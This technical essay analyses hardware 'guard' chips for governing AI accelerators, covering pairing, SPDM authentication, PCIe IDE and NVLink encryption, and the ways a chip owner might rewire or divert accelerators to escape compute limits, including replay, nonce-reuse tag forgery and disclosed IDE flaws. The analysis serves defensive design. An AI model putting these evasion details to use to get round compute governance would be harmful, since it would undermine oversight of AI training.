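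In this version, the attacker lacks the guard's private key. Reading out everything stored permanently on the accelerator would not reveal it, because the accelerator stores only the public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses the same principle for its licenses, with the public key built into the chip's wiring and the private key held by an outside authorizer. The nonce prevents the owner from recording one approval and replaying it. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one from any earlier license is about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licenses.

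Alternatively, both chips can store the same secret pairing key and derive each session key from it. The attacker doesn't have the pairing key, but may have both chips that contain it. The off-switch proposal includes such a variant, with 256-bit keys stored in antifuses, tiny connections that a manufacturer can make but not undo. Sharing a key needs simpler circuitry and avoids the public-key methods that quantum computers may be able to break, but the accelerator now contains a secret worth stealing.

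In both versions, an ungoverned host also lacks the current session key. It can connect to the accelerator's wires, but it can't produce a message the accelerator will accept.

The guard's approval has to cover the session key, not just permission to run. Suppose the guard only signs a message meaning "this accelerator may operate". The owner could leave the few wires that carry this message connected to the guard and reroute all the data links. The accelerator would then receive genuine approvals while exchanging unencrypted data with an ungoverned host. Operating licenses used alone have this limit. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposes a security module that lets a chip function only with a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. That would help against a buyer who obtained chips illegally, but it controls only whether a chip runs, not which devices it exchanges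 data with.

The circuitry that enforces the rule also has to be on the accelerator itself, because an owner could replace host software or a component on the board. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems, calls for, as a key measure, accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory whatever software the host runs. But in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host processor. The standard cites a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and the host processor does not have to be trusted. It also warns that hardware security features take years to develop, so buyers have to approach manufacturers before a chip's architecture is settled.

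This kind of authorization loses part of the interlock's appeal, because outsiders now have to trust that a small circuit inside a closed chip keeps the links shut and has no secret override. That circuit is much less to verify than the whole accelerator, but a rival government might still want to take sample chips apart to check.

### Pairing and diverted accelerators

An accelerator that works this way is paired with its guard. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues warned about diversion but exempted paired accelerators, provided the chip "cannot operate without a particular secure processor". An accelerator that opens its links only with its own guard's authorization meets this condition. Outer-link encryption doesn't, because a diverted accelerator would operate normally with an ungoverned host.

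Each accelerator must be paired with a particular guard. If it accepted any genuine guard, the owner could use one guard to authorize thousands of accelerators, unless the guard kept track of which ones it had approved. The guard must also accept only its own accelerator. Otherwise, the owner could leave the guard connected to the governed cluster, unplug its accelerator and attach another device on the inner side. The guard would then decrypt the cluster's traffic and pass it to the substitute.

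Pairing is already common in consumer electronics. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how the built-in Touch ID fingerprint sensor connects to the Secure Enclave, the part of the device that checks fingerprints. At the factory, Apple gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a random shared key, different for every pair. Each component contributes a random key to establish a session key, and they then encrypt and authenticate the fingerprint data. The device's main processor forwards the data to the Secure Enclave but can't read it. This is evidence that manufacturers can handle pairing keys at large scale, but it is little evidence about encryption at NVLink speeds, because a fingerprint sensor sends far less data than an accelerator.

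Some server processors can be locked so that they work only on certain boards. In 2018, ServeTheHome put an AMD EPYC processor into a Dell server and found that it would not work in other test systems afterward. The cause was a feature called Platform Secure Boot. AMD explained that a board using this feature sets one-time fuses in the processor, which bind it to the key the server maker uses to sign its startup software. The processor then works only on boards that use the same key.

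This binding would be too loose for a guard, because the processor accepts any board that uses the key, not just one particular board. It also comes too late, because AMD ships the processors unlocked, so someone who diverts one before its first start on such a board gets an unrestricted chip. An accelerator's links would need to be closed when it leaves the factory and stay closed until pairing is complete. The off-switch design has a similar default, since its usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

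According to ServeTheHome, HPE instead put the check into its own management chip on the server board and left the processors unlocked. This protects the board from unauthorized startup software but doesn't stop the owner from moving the processor to another board. Outer-link encryption has the same weakness, since the protection stays behind when someone removes the accelerator.

Someone also has to decide who may pair the chips. If a blank accelerator accepted the first guard connected to it, a smuggler could pair it with a fake one. The manufacturer could prevent this by building an authority's public key into the accelerator, which would then accept a guard only if that authority had signed a certificate identifying both chips. Because every copy of a chip design has the same wiring, the built-in key can identify the authority but not an individual guard. The guard's identity has to come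 from fuses or from the certificate.

Fuses are harder to change, but if the guard breaks, the accelerator becomes useless too. Certificates would allow repairs, because the authority could approve a replacement guard. But anyone who could misuse the authority's signing key could pair accelerators with fake guards, so that key would need at least as much protection as the guards.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed the secure pairing of separate components as an open research question, and existing standards answer only part of it. DMTF strongly recommends a unique identity key for each device and lets manufacturers install one device's public key in another during secure production. But its specification does not cover the security guarantees of two specific devices that can communicate only with each other. A guard designer could use the specification's messages but would still have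 to show that such a pair is secure.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a way to make an accelerator depend on its enclosure without adding circuitry to control the links. The designer encrypts something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware (built-in control software) or a set of tuned coefficients, and tampering destroys the key. But many accelerators use the same firmware, so an attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, can use it on all of them. A pairing key unique to each accelerator avoids this weakness.

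Rewriting the rules can't add pairing to an accelerator that left the factory without it, so older chips would remain usable without guards. The guards on newer accelerators would still need outer-link encryption to recognize each other and reject traffic from older chips.

### Forming a cluster when one accelerator is rewired

Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming encrypted clusters has seven steps. Suppose an owner wants to train a model on three accelerators, A, B and C, in separate servers. Each came with a guard, but the owner has rewired C so that its data bypass guard C. The accelerators are not paired with their guards, so the encryption covers only the outer links.

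1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which. With three accelerators that all exchange data, the list has six entries, because A to B and B to A count separately.
2. Each guard uses the list to work out where it will send data. Guard A finds B and C, and guard B finds A and C. No guard acts for accelerator C, so the owner's software has to imitate one.
3. Guards A and B obtain the public keys of the devices they will send to. The keys come from a stored table or from an outside governance system, which also issues an approval certificate. Both find guard C's public key, because nobody has reported that guard C is out of use.
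4. Guard A generates a random session key, K_A, and loads it into the engine that encrypts its outgoing data. Guard B does the same with K_B. The owner's software makes up a key for accelerator C, K_C.
5. Guard A encrypts K_A once with guard B's public key and once with guard C's, and sends out both copies. Guard B does the same for its own two recipients. The owner's software encrypts K_C with the public keys of guards A and B.
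6. Guards A and B decrypt each other's session keys. Copies of K_A and K_B also reach accelerator C, but opening them takes guard C's private key, which is inside guard C. Guards A and B can decrypt K_C as well, and they may now check whether C has approval to communicate with them.
7. The guards load the session keys that they have approved into the engines that decrypt incoming data.

A and B can now work together, and C can't read their traffic. C can send data only if the guards skip the optional check in step 6. They will then accept whatever C sends under K_C, which gives C a one-way connection into the governed cluster. That isn't enough for normal training, because every accelerator needs the others' results. But C could still do unrecorded work, such as preparing data, and deliver the output as if it came from a guarded device.

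The check must also prove that K_C came from guard C. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the certificate from step 3 could serve as proof of approval. If it states only that C may send data to B, it would not prove where K_C came from, because the owner could have requested it while guard C was still working and could present it again later. A signature on K_C with guard C's private key would prove this, as long as it also covers something new, such as a nonce from the receiver. If accelerator C were paired, the attack would fail before this check, because C would not open its links to the software imitating its guard.

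An outside system in step 3 can also set time or bandwidth limits, and if every guard has to ask it for permission, it has a record of each cluster before the work begins. If inspectors discovered that guard C was missing, they could have the system withdraw C's approval. A stored table works without contacting an authority, but it would need an update before the other guards stopped trusting C. The manufacturer would normally supply the table. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production could publish its own table, so that others could compare them.

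Some network switches combine the data passing through them, for example by adding up results from many accelerators, and they can't do this with encrypted data. Such a switch would have to become a guarded device itself, decrypting what arrives and encrypting what it sends on. A switch that only forwards traffic doesn't need these keys.

### One key for each sender

In this protocol, every guard encrypts all its outgoing data with a single session key and gives that key to all its recipients. AI training often sends the same data from one accelerator to many others, so this saves a lot of work. If 2,048 accelerators all exchanged data directly, the two options would compare as follows:

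One key for each sender: 2,048 keys

One key for each sender and recipient: 2,048 × 2,047 = 4,192,256 keys

A single key also lets a guard encrypt a message once and send identical copies to every recipient, rather than encrypt it 2,047 times with separate keys.

The weakness is that this type of authenticated encryption uses the same key to make and check tags. Guard B needs K_A to read A's messages, but with K_A it could also create messages that every other guard would accept as coming from A. A working guard would not do this, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who compromises one guard could use the sender keys it holds to read or fake transmissions from those senders.

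In the 2,048-member cluster, each guard holds the session keys of the 2,047 others. If the owner could extract the keys from a single guard, a rewired accelerator could read all the cluster's traffic and send data under any other member's name. A separate key for each sender-recipient pair would limit the exposure to traffic to and from the compromised guard.

To counter the impersonation, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of what it has sent. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The sender signs the hash with a private key that it never shares, and the recipients compare the signed hash with a hash of what they received. If someone has inserted a false message, the two hashes don't match.

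This detects a false message only at the next signature, and the recipient may have used the message by then. Lost data would also cause a mismatch, so the guards need a way to tell an unreliable connection from an attack. The signatures also don't prevent eavesdropping, so an attacker with the sender's key can read the traffic until the sender changes the key and withholds the new one from the compromised guard.

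### Guards that only issue keys

If both the inner and the outer link are encrypted, a guard that reads all the traffic has to decrypt every byte on one side and encrypt it again on the other. By the earlier estimate for an H100, encrypting all NVLink traffic once takes about 3.4% of the chip's computing power, so the guard would need the equivalent of about 6.8% to do both. The accelerator would also need its own encryption engines.

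A guard could instead decide which keys the accelerator may use, without handling the data. PCIe already has suitable commands. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM* documents them for Caliptra, an open-source security component that Petrie and colleagues consider a possible starting point for a guard. Through a secure SPDM session, a controller can load a key into a device's encryption engine and tell the engine when to start and stop using it. Each key is 256 bits (32 bytes), so a small, slow guard could manage the keys for a link that carries hundreds of gigabytes per second.

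The guards could agree on session keys through the cluster formation protocol, then load them into the accelerators' encryption engines instead of their own. The accelerators would exchange data directly. Each accelerator would have to accept key commands only from its paired guard, because if an ungoverned host could also send them, the owner could choose the keys. Under that condition, rewiring the data links gains the owner nothing, because those links have no guard to bypass and two accelerators can communicate only if their guards have given them matching keys.

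If the owner removes the guard after it has issued a key, the accelerator can still use that key for the current session, and the owner can block any later command to stop. The key therefore has to expire by itself, through a timer or counter on the accelerator die. The off-switch proposal has a suitable mechanism, an allowance that falls with every authorized operation and halts the chip's essential logic when it reaches zero.

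A guard that only issues keys controls who communicates, but not what they send. This is enough for some rules and not for others:

| Rule | Guard that reads the traffic | Guard that only issues keys |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of accelerators in a cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Stop communication when a license expires | Yes | Yes, if keys expire on the accelerator |
| Allow data to go only to approved devices | Yes | Yes |
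| Check where training data came from | Yes, if the data carry signed records | No |
| Count the computation behind a model | Yes, with logs and sample checks | Only an upper limit for each session |

The upper limit in the last row follows from the size of the cluster and the lifetime of its keys. If the guards approve 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the most the cluster can do at the peak rate used in the earlier estimate is

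1,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The guard processors can't detect whether the accelerators are training a new model, continuing to train an old one or answering customers' questions. The owner could save a model at the end of one session and continue training it in the next, so that the total computation would exceed the limit even though no single session did. The guards could still enforce a rule about cluster size, but a rule about the total computation used to train one model would require a guard that can identify which model enters and leaves the cluster.

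Designers could also combine the two approaches. The interlock that Petrie and Aarne consider ideal reads from a buffer and directly controls the encryption hardware. Such a guard could issue the keys, keep copies and decrypt only a random sample of the traffic. Checking 1% of an H100's NVLink traffic would mean reading 9 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The guard has to choose the sample, and the sample has to come from the real link. If the owner controls the copy that reaches the guard, the owner can leave out the forbidden part of the work, unless the messages carry authenticated counters that reveal the gaps.

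## What happens on a link when one end lacks the key

Suppose an owner moves a paired accelerator to a board without a guard and connects its PCIe lanes to an ungoverned host. The wiring works and the host runs whatever software the owner chooses, so the owner lacks only the guard's private key.

PCIe's own encryption feature, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), provides a step-by-step example of such a connection. IDE arrived with PCIe 6.0, though some version 5 hardware also supports it. It protects packets with AES-GCM and gets its keys through SPDM, the protocol devices use to prove their identity. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

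### The electrical link comes up

When the board powers up, the two chips detect each other, agree on a speed and a number of lanes, and start exchanging bits. None of these steps requires a key, so they work even if one chip lacks it. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, places IDE one level higher, between the layer that forms packets and the layer that carries them across the wire.

IDE does not protect the link's control messages, its sequence numbers or the checksum that catches transmission errors, according to slides by two Intel engineers, *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021). The slides cover CXL, a related standard that uses PCIe's form of IDE for part of its traffic. The host can produce all three unprotected elements without a key, so its diagnostic software may well report a healthy link.

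The receiver verifies each packet's checksum before decrypting it. If noise damages a packet, the sender transmits it again, and the damaged copy never reaches IDE. Poor soldering therefore slows a link but rarely looks like tampering.

### The identity check fails

Next, the accelerator must check whether it is connected to its guard. The SPDM messages for this check are unencrypted because the two sides don't share a key yet.

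1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The host can do this.
2. The accelerator asks for the guard's certificate. The host may be able to supply it, because certificates aren't secret and the owner could have copied this one earlier.
3. The accelerator sends a nonce and asks for a signature made with the guard's private key. The host can't produce one, and the accelerator ends the exchange.

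The whole attempt takes a fraction of a second. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) measured about 50 milliseconds for a typical successful start-up and 17.4 milliseconds for the slowest message.

The host usually checks the device, as in the startup firmware that *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes. A paired accelerator therefore has to reverse the roles and check the host. DMTF explains that SPDM allows this by letting a device embed its own requests in its replies to the host.

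The owner may still have the board's original guard and could try to use it to authenticate the host. The host would forward the accelerator's nonce to the guard and return the guard's signature. If the accelerator required only that signature, it would accept the host as its guard. SPDM's key exchange prevents this because the signature also covers the values from which the two sides compute their session key. The host can relay these values but can't compute the key from them, and if it substitutes its own values, the signature no longer matches. According to CHIPS Alliance, the last message of the exchange confirms the key and binds each party's identity to it. The host can therefore only pass messages between the accelerator and its guard.

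This stage has had a serious design flaw. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), Cremers, Dax and Naska modeled SPDM 1.2 in Tamarin, a program that searches protocols for attacks and can also prove that there are none of a given kind. They found that someone on the network could completely break authentication in the mode for devices that already share a secret key. The attack mixes messages from different modes, and they carried it out on SPDM's reference software. DMTF registered it as critical, with a severity of 9 out of 10.

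An accelerator that used this mode for pairing might therefore have accepted an ungoverned host. DMTF has since adopted the researchers' fix, and Cremers and colleagues proved the corrected protocol secure in their model. The proof assumes that the underlying cryptography is unbreakable and doesn't cover programming errors in a particular chip. If a manufacturer had built the flawed version into fixed circuitry before the fix, no update could have repaired it.

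### Tags and counters

With the real guard in place, the two chips would now have a secure session. According to Cadence, the session then delivers the IDE keys, software configures the connection, and encrypted traffic begins. The ungoverned host has no session, so it can't deliver keys that the accelerator will accept, but it can still send packets over the link.

To see why they fail, it helps to know how AES-GCM treats a packet. The sender feeds the key and a nonce into AES, which turns them into a random-looking stream, 16 bytes at a time. IDE uses a counter value as the nonce. With ⊕ for the bit-flipping operation described earlier, encryption is

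encrypted block i = data block i ⊕ AES(key, nonce, i)

For the tag, AES-GCM treats the packet's blocks, X₁ to Xₘ, as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomial at H, a secret number that it derives from the key, and then hides the result with a mask that depends on the key and the nonce:

tag = (X₁·Hᵐ + X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ + … + Xₘ·H) ⊕ mask

The multiplication follows rules that keep every result 128 bits long. IDE sends 96 bits of each tag. The tag covers the packet's header as well as its data, but the header stays readable, so an eavesdropper can see the address and size of each transfer.

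In the CXL version that Makaram and Harriman describe, the two sides agree on the counter's starting value during the key exchange and each adds one for every tag, so the counter is never sent over the link. If an attacker records packet 1,000 and resends it when packet 5,000 is due, the receiver computes the tag for position 5,000, which doesn't match the tag on the old packet.

PCIe allows some kinds of packets to overtake others, so IDE gives each kind its own sequence and adds counters that track the order between them. Cadence explains that without these, someone could reorder or delete packets and cause a device to read or write outdated data.

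| What the ungoverned host sends | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Packets encrypted with a key of its own | The tags don't match |
| Genuine packets recorded in an earlier session | The session key has changed |
| Genuine packets recorded earlier in the same session | The counter has moved on |
| Genuine packets with some bits altered | The tag covers both header and data |
| Unencrypted packets | Nothing, unless the accelerator refuses them |

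### The response to a failed check

On CXL, according to Makaram and Harriman, an IDE receiver that gets a bad packet drops it, reports the error and then drops all later IDE traffic until someone resets the link. The reset erases the keys, so the two devices have to set up keys again. On PCIe, SemiWiki similarly says that a failed check can move the connection from a "secure" to an "insecure" state.

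The tag alone makes guessing hopeless. There are 2⁹⁶ possible tags, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸. At a billion blind forgeries a second, the average wait for one success is

7.9 × 10²⁸ ÷ 10⁹ per second ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ seconds ≈ 2.5 trillion years

A forger who cleverly alters long packets can improve on blind guessing by a factor of roughly the number of 16-byte blocks in the packet. A PCIe packet holds at most 4,096 bytes of data, or 256 blocks, so a successful forgery would still take about 10 billion years.

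Shutting down after each failure makes the forger's odds far worse. If every new session took 50 milliseconds, a forger would get 20 guesses a second and wait about 10²⁰ years for one to succeed. The ungoverned host couldn't start those sessions itself because it fails the identity check, so it would have to interfere with sessions between the accelerator and the real guard.

Designers have to decide whether the receiver may use data before it has checked the tag, and CXL allows either choice. In "containment" mode, one tag covers five 64-byte units of data, and the receiver holds them back until the check succeeds. In "skid" mode, one tag covers 128 units and the receiver can release them immediately, which saves time and bandwidth. An accelerator in skid mode could therefore act on about 8 kilobytes of altered data before the check failed. That may be acceptable if the guard only has to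 detect tampering, but a guard that has to stop a forbidden instruction from running needs containment.

### Refusing unencrypted traffic

This protection works only if the accelerator rejects unencrypted traffic, which the standards don't guarantee. Synopsys, which sells PCIe circuit designs, describes IDE as "optional capabilities for PCIe devices". Connections start in the insecure state, as Cadence notes, and stay there until the two sides have set up IDE. The SPDM specification provides the means to enforce a security policy but, in DMTF's words, "does not specify individual policy decisions". An ungoverned host can therefore skip SPDM and send unencrypted packets, and an ordinary accelerator would process them, just as PCIe devices did before IDE existed.

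Switching IDE on may not be enough either, because it can leave some traffic unencrypted. IDE's end-to-end mode encrypts only packets for chosen addresses or devices (Manocha, 2025, *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems*).

TDISP, a protocol built on IDE, has a similar gap for a guard designer. It lets a protected virtual machine use a device without trusting the rest of the host. According to Manocha, the device's protected memory accepts only packets marked as coming from a trusted environment, while the device handles packets to the rest of its memory normally. This helps a cloud customer keep data from the host's owner, but it wouldn't stop the owner from using the accelerator, because the owner could run the whole job in unprotected memory.

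Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* says that a device expecting a direct encrypted link will fail to establish a secure connection if someone has inserted a switch. This failure stops the owner from bypassing the guard only if the device then refuses to work without encryption.

A paired accelerator would have to meet stricter rules:

- Until its guard has proved its identity, the accelerator accepts no reads or writes of its memory and sends no data of its own. It can't refuse everything, because the SPDM messages and the basic steps by which a host discovers a device come before any key. These should reach only a few registers and never the memory or the processing units.
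- After a failed check, the links close and stay closed until the guard has authenticated again.
- No setting, startup software or debug mode can turn the rule off. DMTF warns against trusting a device whose debug mode can expose or change its keys.
- The rule covers every data link. An accelerator that refused unencrypted PCIe but accepted unencrypted NVLink could still exchange data with other rewired accelerators.

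Evaluators can test much of this from outside by connecting the accelerator to an ordinary host, never starting SPDM, and trying every kind of read and write. They should repeat the test after deliberately making a check fail. These tests would expose a careless design but could miss a secret override.

### Why a repeated counter value breaks AES-GCM

Repeating a counter value with the same key causes two problems. The first is that it can reveal data. In the earlier four-bit example, the stream 0110 turned the message 1011 into 1101. If the sender uses the same stream for a second message, 0011, the result is 0101. An eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages, and the stream cancels out:

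1101 ⊕ 0101 = 1000 = 1011 ⊕ 0011

Anyone who knows one of the messages can now work out the other.

The second problem affects the tags. Take a simplified version with ordinary numbers, in which the tag is the message times H, plus the mask. Let H be 7 and the mask 20. Message 5 then has the tag 55, and message 8 has the tag 76. An attacker who sees both and knows that the mask was the same can calculate

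H = (76 − 55) ÷ (8 − 5) = 7

The mask is then 55 − 5 × 7 = 20, and the attacker can compute a valid tag for any other message. The real equations are harder, but a computer can solve them. IDE omits 32 of the tag's 128 bits, so one repeat would leave about four billion candidates for H, and a second would almost certainly narrow them to one.

Petrie and Aarne write that a repeat could allow attackers to infer "the secret key". Strictly speaking, it exposes H, which protects only the tags, and the encryption key stays secret. With H, an attacker on the wire can still intercept a genuine packet, flip bits in it and compute a new tag that the receiver accepts. An attacker who also knows the original data can choose exactly what the altered packet will decrypt to. The owner of an accelerator often knows this data, having supplied it, and could replace an approved program with a forbidden one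 on its way from the guard.

The guard needs a new session key after every reset. If it stored the old key and loaded it again after a power failure, with the counter back at its starting value, every packet would repeat an old nonce. The owner can cause a power failure at any time. Without a reset, the counter in the CXL version would take about 585 years to return to its starting value, since it has 64 bits, even at a billion tags a second.

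Petrie and Aarne's cluster protocol, with one key for each sender, needs similar care. If guard A kept a separate counter for each recipient and started them all at zero, its first packet to B and its first packet to C would use the same key and nonce. A single counter for all of A's traffic avoids this. But B would receive only some of the counter's values, so A would have to include the current value in each packet.

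### The IDE flaws disclosed in 2025

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (December 9, 2025) describes three flaws that four Intel employees found in the specification itself, so a manufacturer could follow it and still build a vulnerable device. The table uses the names from Intel (2025), and the explanations draw on AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025).

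| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Forbidden IDE Reordering | Someone on the link can replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection |
| Completion Timeout Redirection | A device gives up waiting for an answer and reuses the request's label, so a late answer can reach the wrong request |
| Delayed Posted Redirection | Write commands from an old session arrive after a change of keys, and the device carries them out in the new session |

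PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCIe, warned that the consequences could include information disclosure, greater access rights for an attacker, or denial of service (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD nevertheless rate all three flaws as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10.

None of the flaws appears to help a rewired accelerator or an ungoverned host that has no key. They cause a device to misplace or mistime packets, but they don't reveal the key or let an outsider compute a valid tag. A party that never completed the key exchange has no session to disturb, and it still couldn't read the accelerator's data or send the accelerator a new program.

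These flaws could matter where the guard is still in place and the owner interferes with the wires between it and the accelerator. Reordered packets might lead the accelerator to work on old data while the guard's log shows newer data. A delayed write might carry something approved under an expired license into the next session. The low severity ratings are also less reassuring for a guard than for an ordinary server. The attacker Intel describes must already control the system software and be able to carry out a highly complex attack. The owner of a governed accelerator has that control from the start and can also reach the wires.

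The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. PCI-SIG has drafted a correction for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, which manufacturers can also apply to version 5 hardware. A guard designer would want to include the correction from the start and ensure that both devices have discarded all packets from the old session whenever keys change.

### What the encryption would cost

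The earlier estimate of 3.4% for an H100's NVLink traffic assumed 75 operations per byte. Petrie and Aarne get this figure from the number of steps in AES. With a 256-bit key, AES scrambles the data in 14 rounds. They count four operations per byte in each round, which they round to 50 in total, and add half as much again for the tag. For PCIe, the same calculation gives

(128 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 0.5%

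The study's PCIe formula mistakenly uses the chip's memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11%. The printed answer of 0.5% is correct for the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second given elsewhere in the study.

Together the two links come to about 3.9%. The circuits that do an H100's AI arithmetic aren't designed to run AES, so a manufacturer would add separate encryption engines. The percentage is a rough guide to the size and power use of those engines, not to how much the H100 would slow down. Without suitable hardware, encryption can greatly slow data transfer. In one run of the 2023 SPDM benchmark, it cut a hard drive's reading speed from 2 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second, about a seventieth.

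The added delay can be small because both sides know the next counter value in advance. They can prepare the AES stream before the data arrive and then only have to combine the two. On a packet with 256 bytes of data, a 12-byte tag adds nearly 5%, so IDE saves bandwidth by allowing one tag to cover several packets.

### Checking a random sample

Some guards, especially those added to existing hardware, may be too slow to encrypt everything. For these, Petrie and Aarne outline a cheaper scheme that leaves the data unencrypted and authenticates only a random sample:

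1. When two guards set up a connection, one privately sends the other a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a genuine tag.
3. The sender attaches something that looks like a tag to every other block too, so an attacker can't tell which are genuine.
4. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

If the sender puts a genuine tag on 1 block in 20 and the receiver checks a fifth of those, the receiver checks 1 block in 100 overall. A single forged block then escapes with a probability of 99%. The chance that 500 forged blocks all escape is

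0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If each block is 4 kilobytes, 500 blocks total 2 megabytes, which an H100 can send over NVLink in a few millionths of a second. The scheme would therefore quickly expose a rewired accelerator that tried to take part in training under another device's name. It is much weaker against an attacker who needs to change only one block, such as a log entry recording how much computation an accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating such high-priority blocks.

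The choice of which blocks to sample also has to stay secret. If the encryption hardware ran only to make genuine tags, its power use could reveal which blocks were safe to forge, so it has to run constantly. An attacker could also forge blocks one at a time and watch for a reaction. To make such tests less informative, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the receiver respond to a mismatch by slowing the connection in a partly random way. But a less predictable response may also give forged data more time to get through.

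The larger drawback is that anyone with access to the wires can read the data. A rewired accelerator connected to them could copy a model's weights as they pass between governed accelerators and continue training the model elsewhere. Checking tags wouldn't detect this, because the rewired accelerator wouldn't have to forge anything.

The savings are modest for a new design. Tags account for a third of the estimated computation, so authenticating every NVLink block without encrypting any would take about 1.1% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3.4% for full protection. Petrie and Aarne say that random checks make a guard's security much harder to reason about. A manufacturer designing new encryption engines has little reason to accept that difficulty to save a few percent of computing power, but random checks may be the best option for a slow guard on an existing accelerator.

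## What current accelerators encrypt on PCIe and NVLink

Nvidia's data-center accelerators have built-in engines that encrypt traffic with the host from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) onward, and NVLink traffic from the Blackwell generation onward. These engines are part of confidential computing, a feature that lets a customer use a machine without trusting the company that operates it. The customer's work runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the operator can't read, and the encryption extends that protection to the accelerator.

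According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the feature should prevent the operator from reading or altering the customer's code and data, even with a recording device on the PCIe wires. Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope.

### From Hopper to Rubin

A Hopper accelerator can't directly read the virtual machine's protected memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts data with AES-GCM and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the operator can see. The accelerator fetches the encrypted data over PCIe and decrypts them into its own memory. Results return the same way.

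This does not use IDE, PCIe's own encryption feature. The packets on the wire are ordinary PCIe packets with encrypted contents. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe IDE as a faster alternative for Blackwell, but software support has been slow. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, reports that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for IDE in February 2026.

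Hopper's original mode allowed only one accelerator per virtual machine, which is too few for a large model. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight accelerators in a server and the four switches that connect them. The accelerators still encrypt their traffic with the host, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance.

NVIDIA (2025) listed both Hopper modes as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read an accelerator's memory directly. Without this direct access, traffic to other servers has to pass through the host, which is a serious handicap for a training cluster.

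Blackwell has dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption. These circuits run at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply, apparently from Nvidia staff, in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software again came later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that encrypts NVLink among up to eight Blackwell accelerators, but according to Nvidia's release notes from the same month, each virtual machine could still use only one accelerator. A user in the forum thread later reported that eight B200s were working together under driver version 590.

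Nvidia announced in January 2026 that confidential computing would cover a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, including its 72 accelerators, their host processors and the NVLink connections among them.

| Generation and mode | Traffic with the host | NVLink traffic | Accelerators per virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single accelerator | Encrypted | Not used | 1 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Unencrypted | 8 |
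| Blackwell, multiple accelerators | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Rubin, rack-scale (as announced) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 72 |

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink. The UALink Consortium, whose members include AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft, published its first full specification in April 2025. UALink can connect up to 1,024 accelerators, and its security component, UALinkSec, can encrypt and authenticate the traffic between them. Like Nvidia's system, it is meant to work with protected virtual machines. An open specification should make it easier for outsiders to design a guard for these links, but the accelerator's manufacturer would still have to make the chip accept keys only from that guard.

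### How an H100 gets its keys

Nvidia has published little about how its system works internally, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the design by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting calls from the closed parts, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They tested single H100s, so their findings cover traffic between the GPU and the host but not NVLink encryption.

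When the virtual machine starts, its driver opens an SPDM session with a small control processor on the accelerator. The two agree on one master secret, from which they derive 44 keys:

| Part of the accelerator | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| Control processor | 2 | Commands from the driver, and the replies |
| Control processor | 2 | Memory transfers between the host and the control processor |
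| Control processor | 2 | Reports of memory errors |
| Security processor | 4 | Commands and data sent to the security processor |
| Security processor | 2 | Commands that erase memory before reuse |
| Copy engines | 32 | Data moved in and out of the accelerator's memory |

The copy engines move data in bulk. An H100 uses eight of them for protected transfers, and each has separate keys for the two directions and for two levels of software, the driver and ordinary applications:

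8 engines × 2 directions × 2 levels = 32 keys

Gu and colleagues think that model weights, training data and programs are encrypted with the copy engines' application keys, but they couldn't confirm this because that part of Nvidia's software is closed. They expect that encrypting traffic between accelerators would require additional keys for each pair, and eight accelerators form 28 pairs.

All 44 keys come from a single secret, so a guard that controlled how the accelerator agrees on that secret would control all the encrypted traffic with the host.

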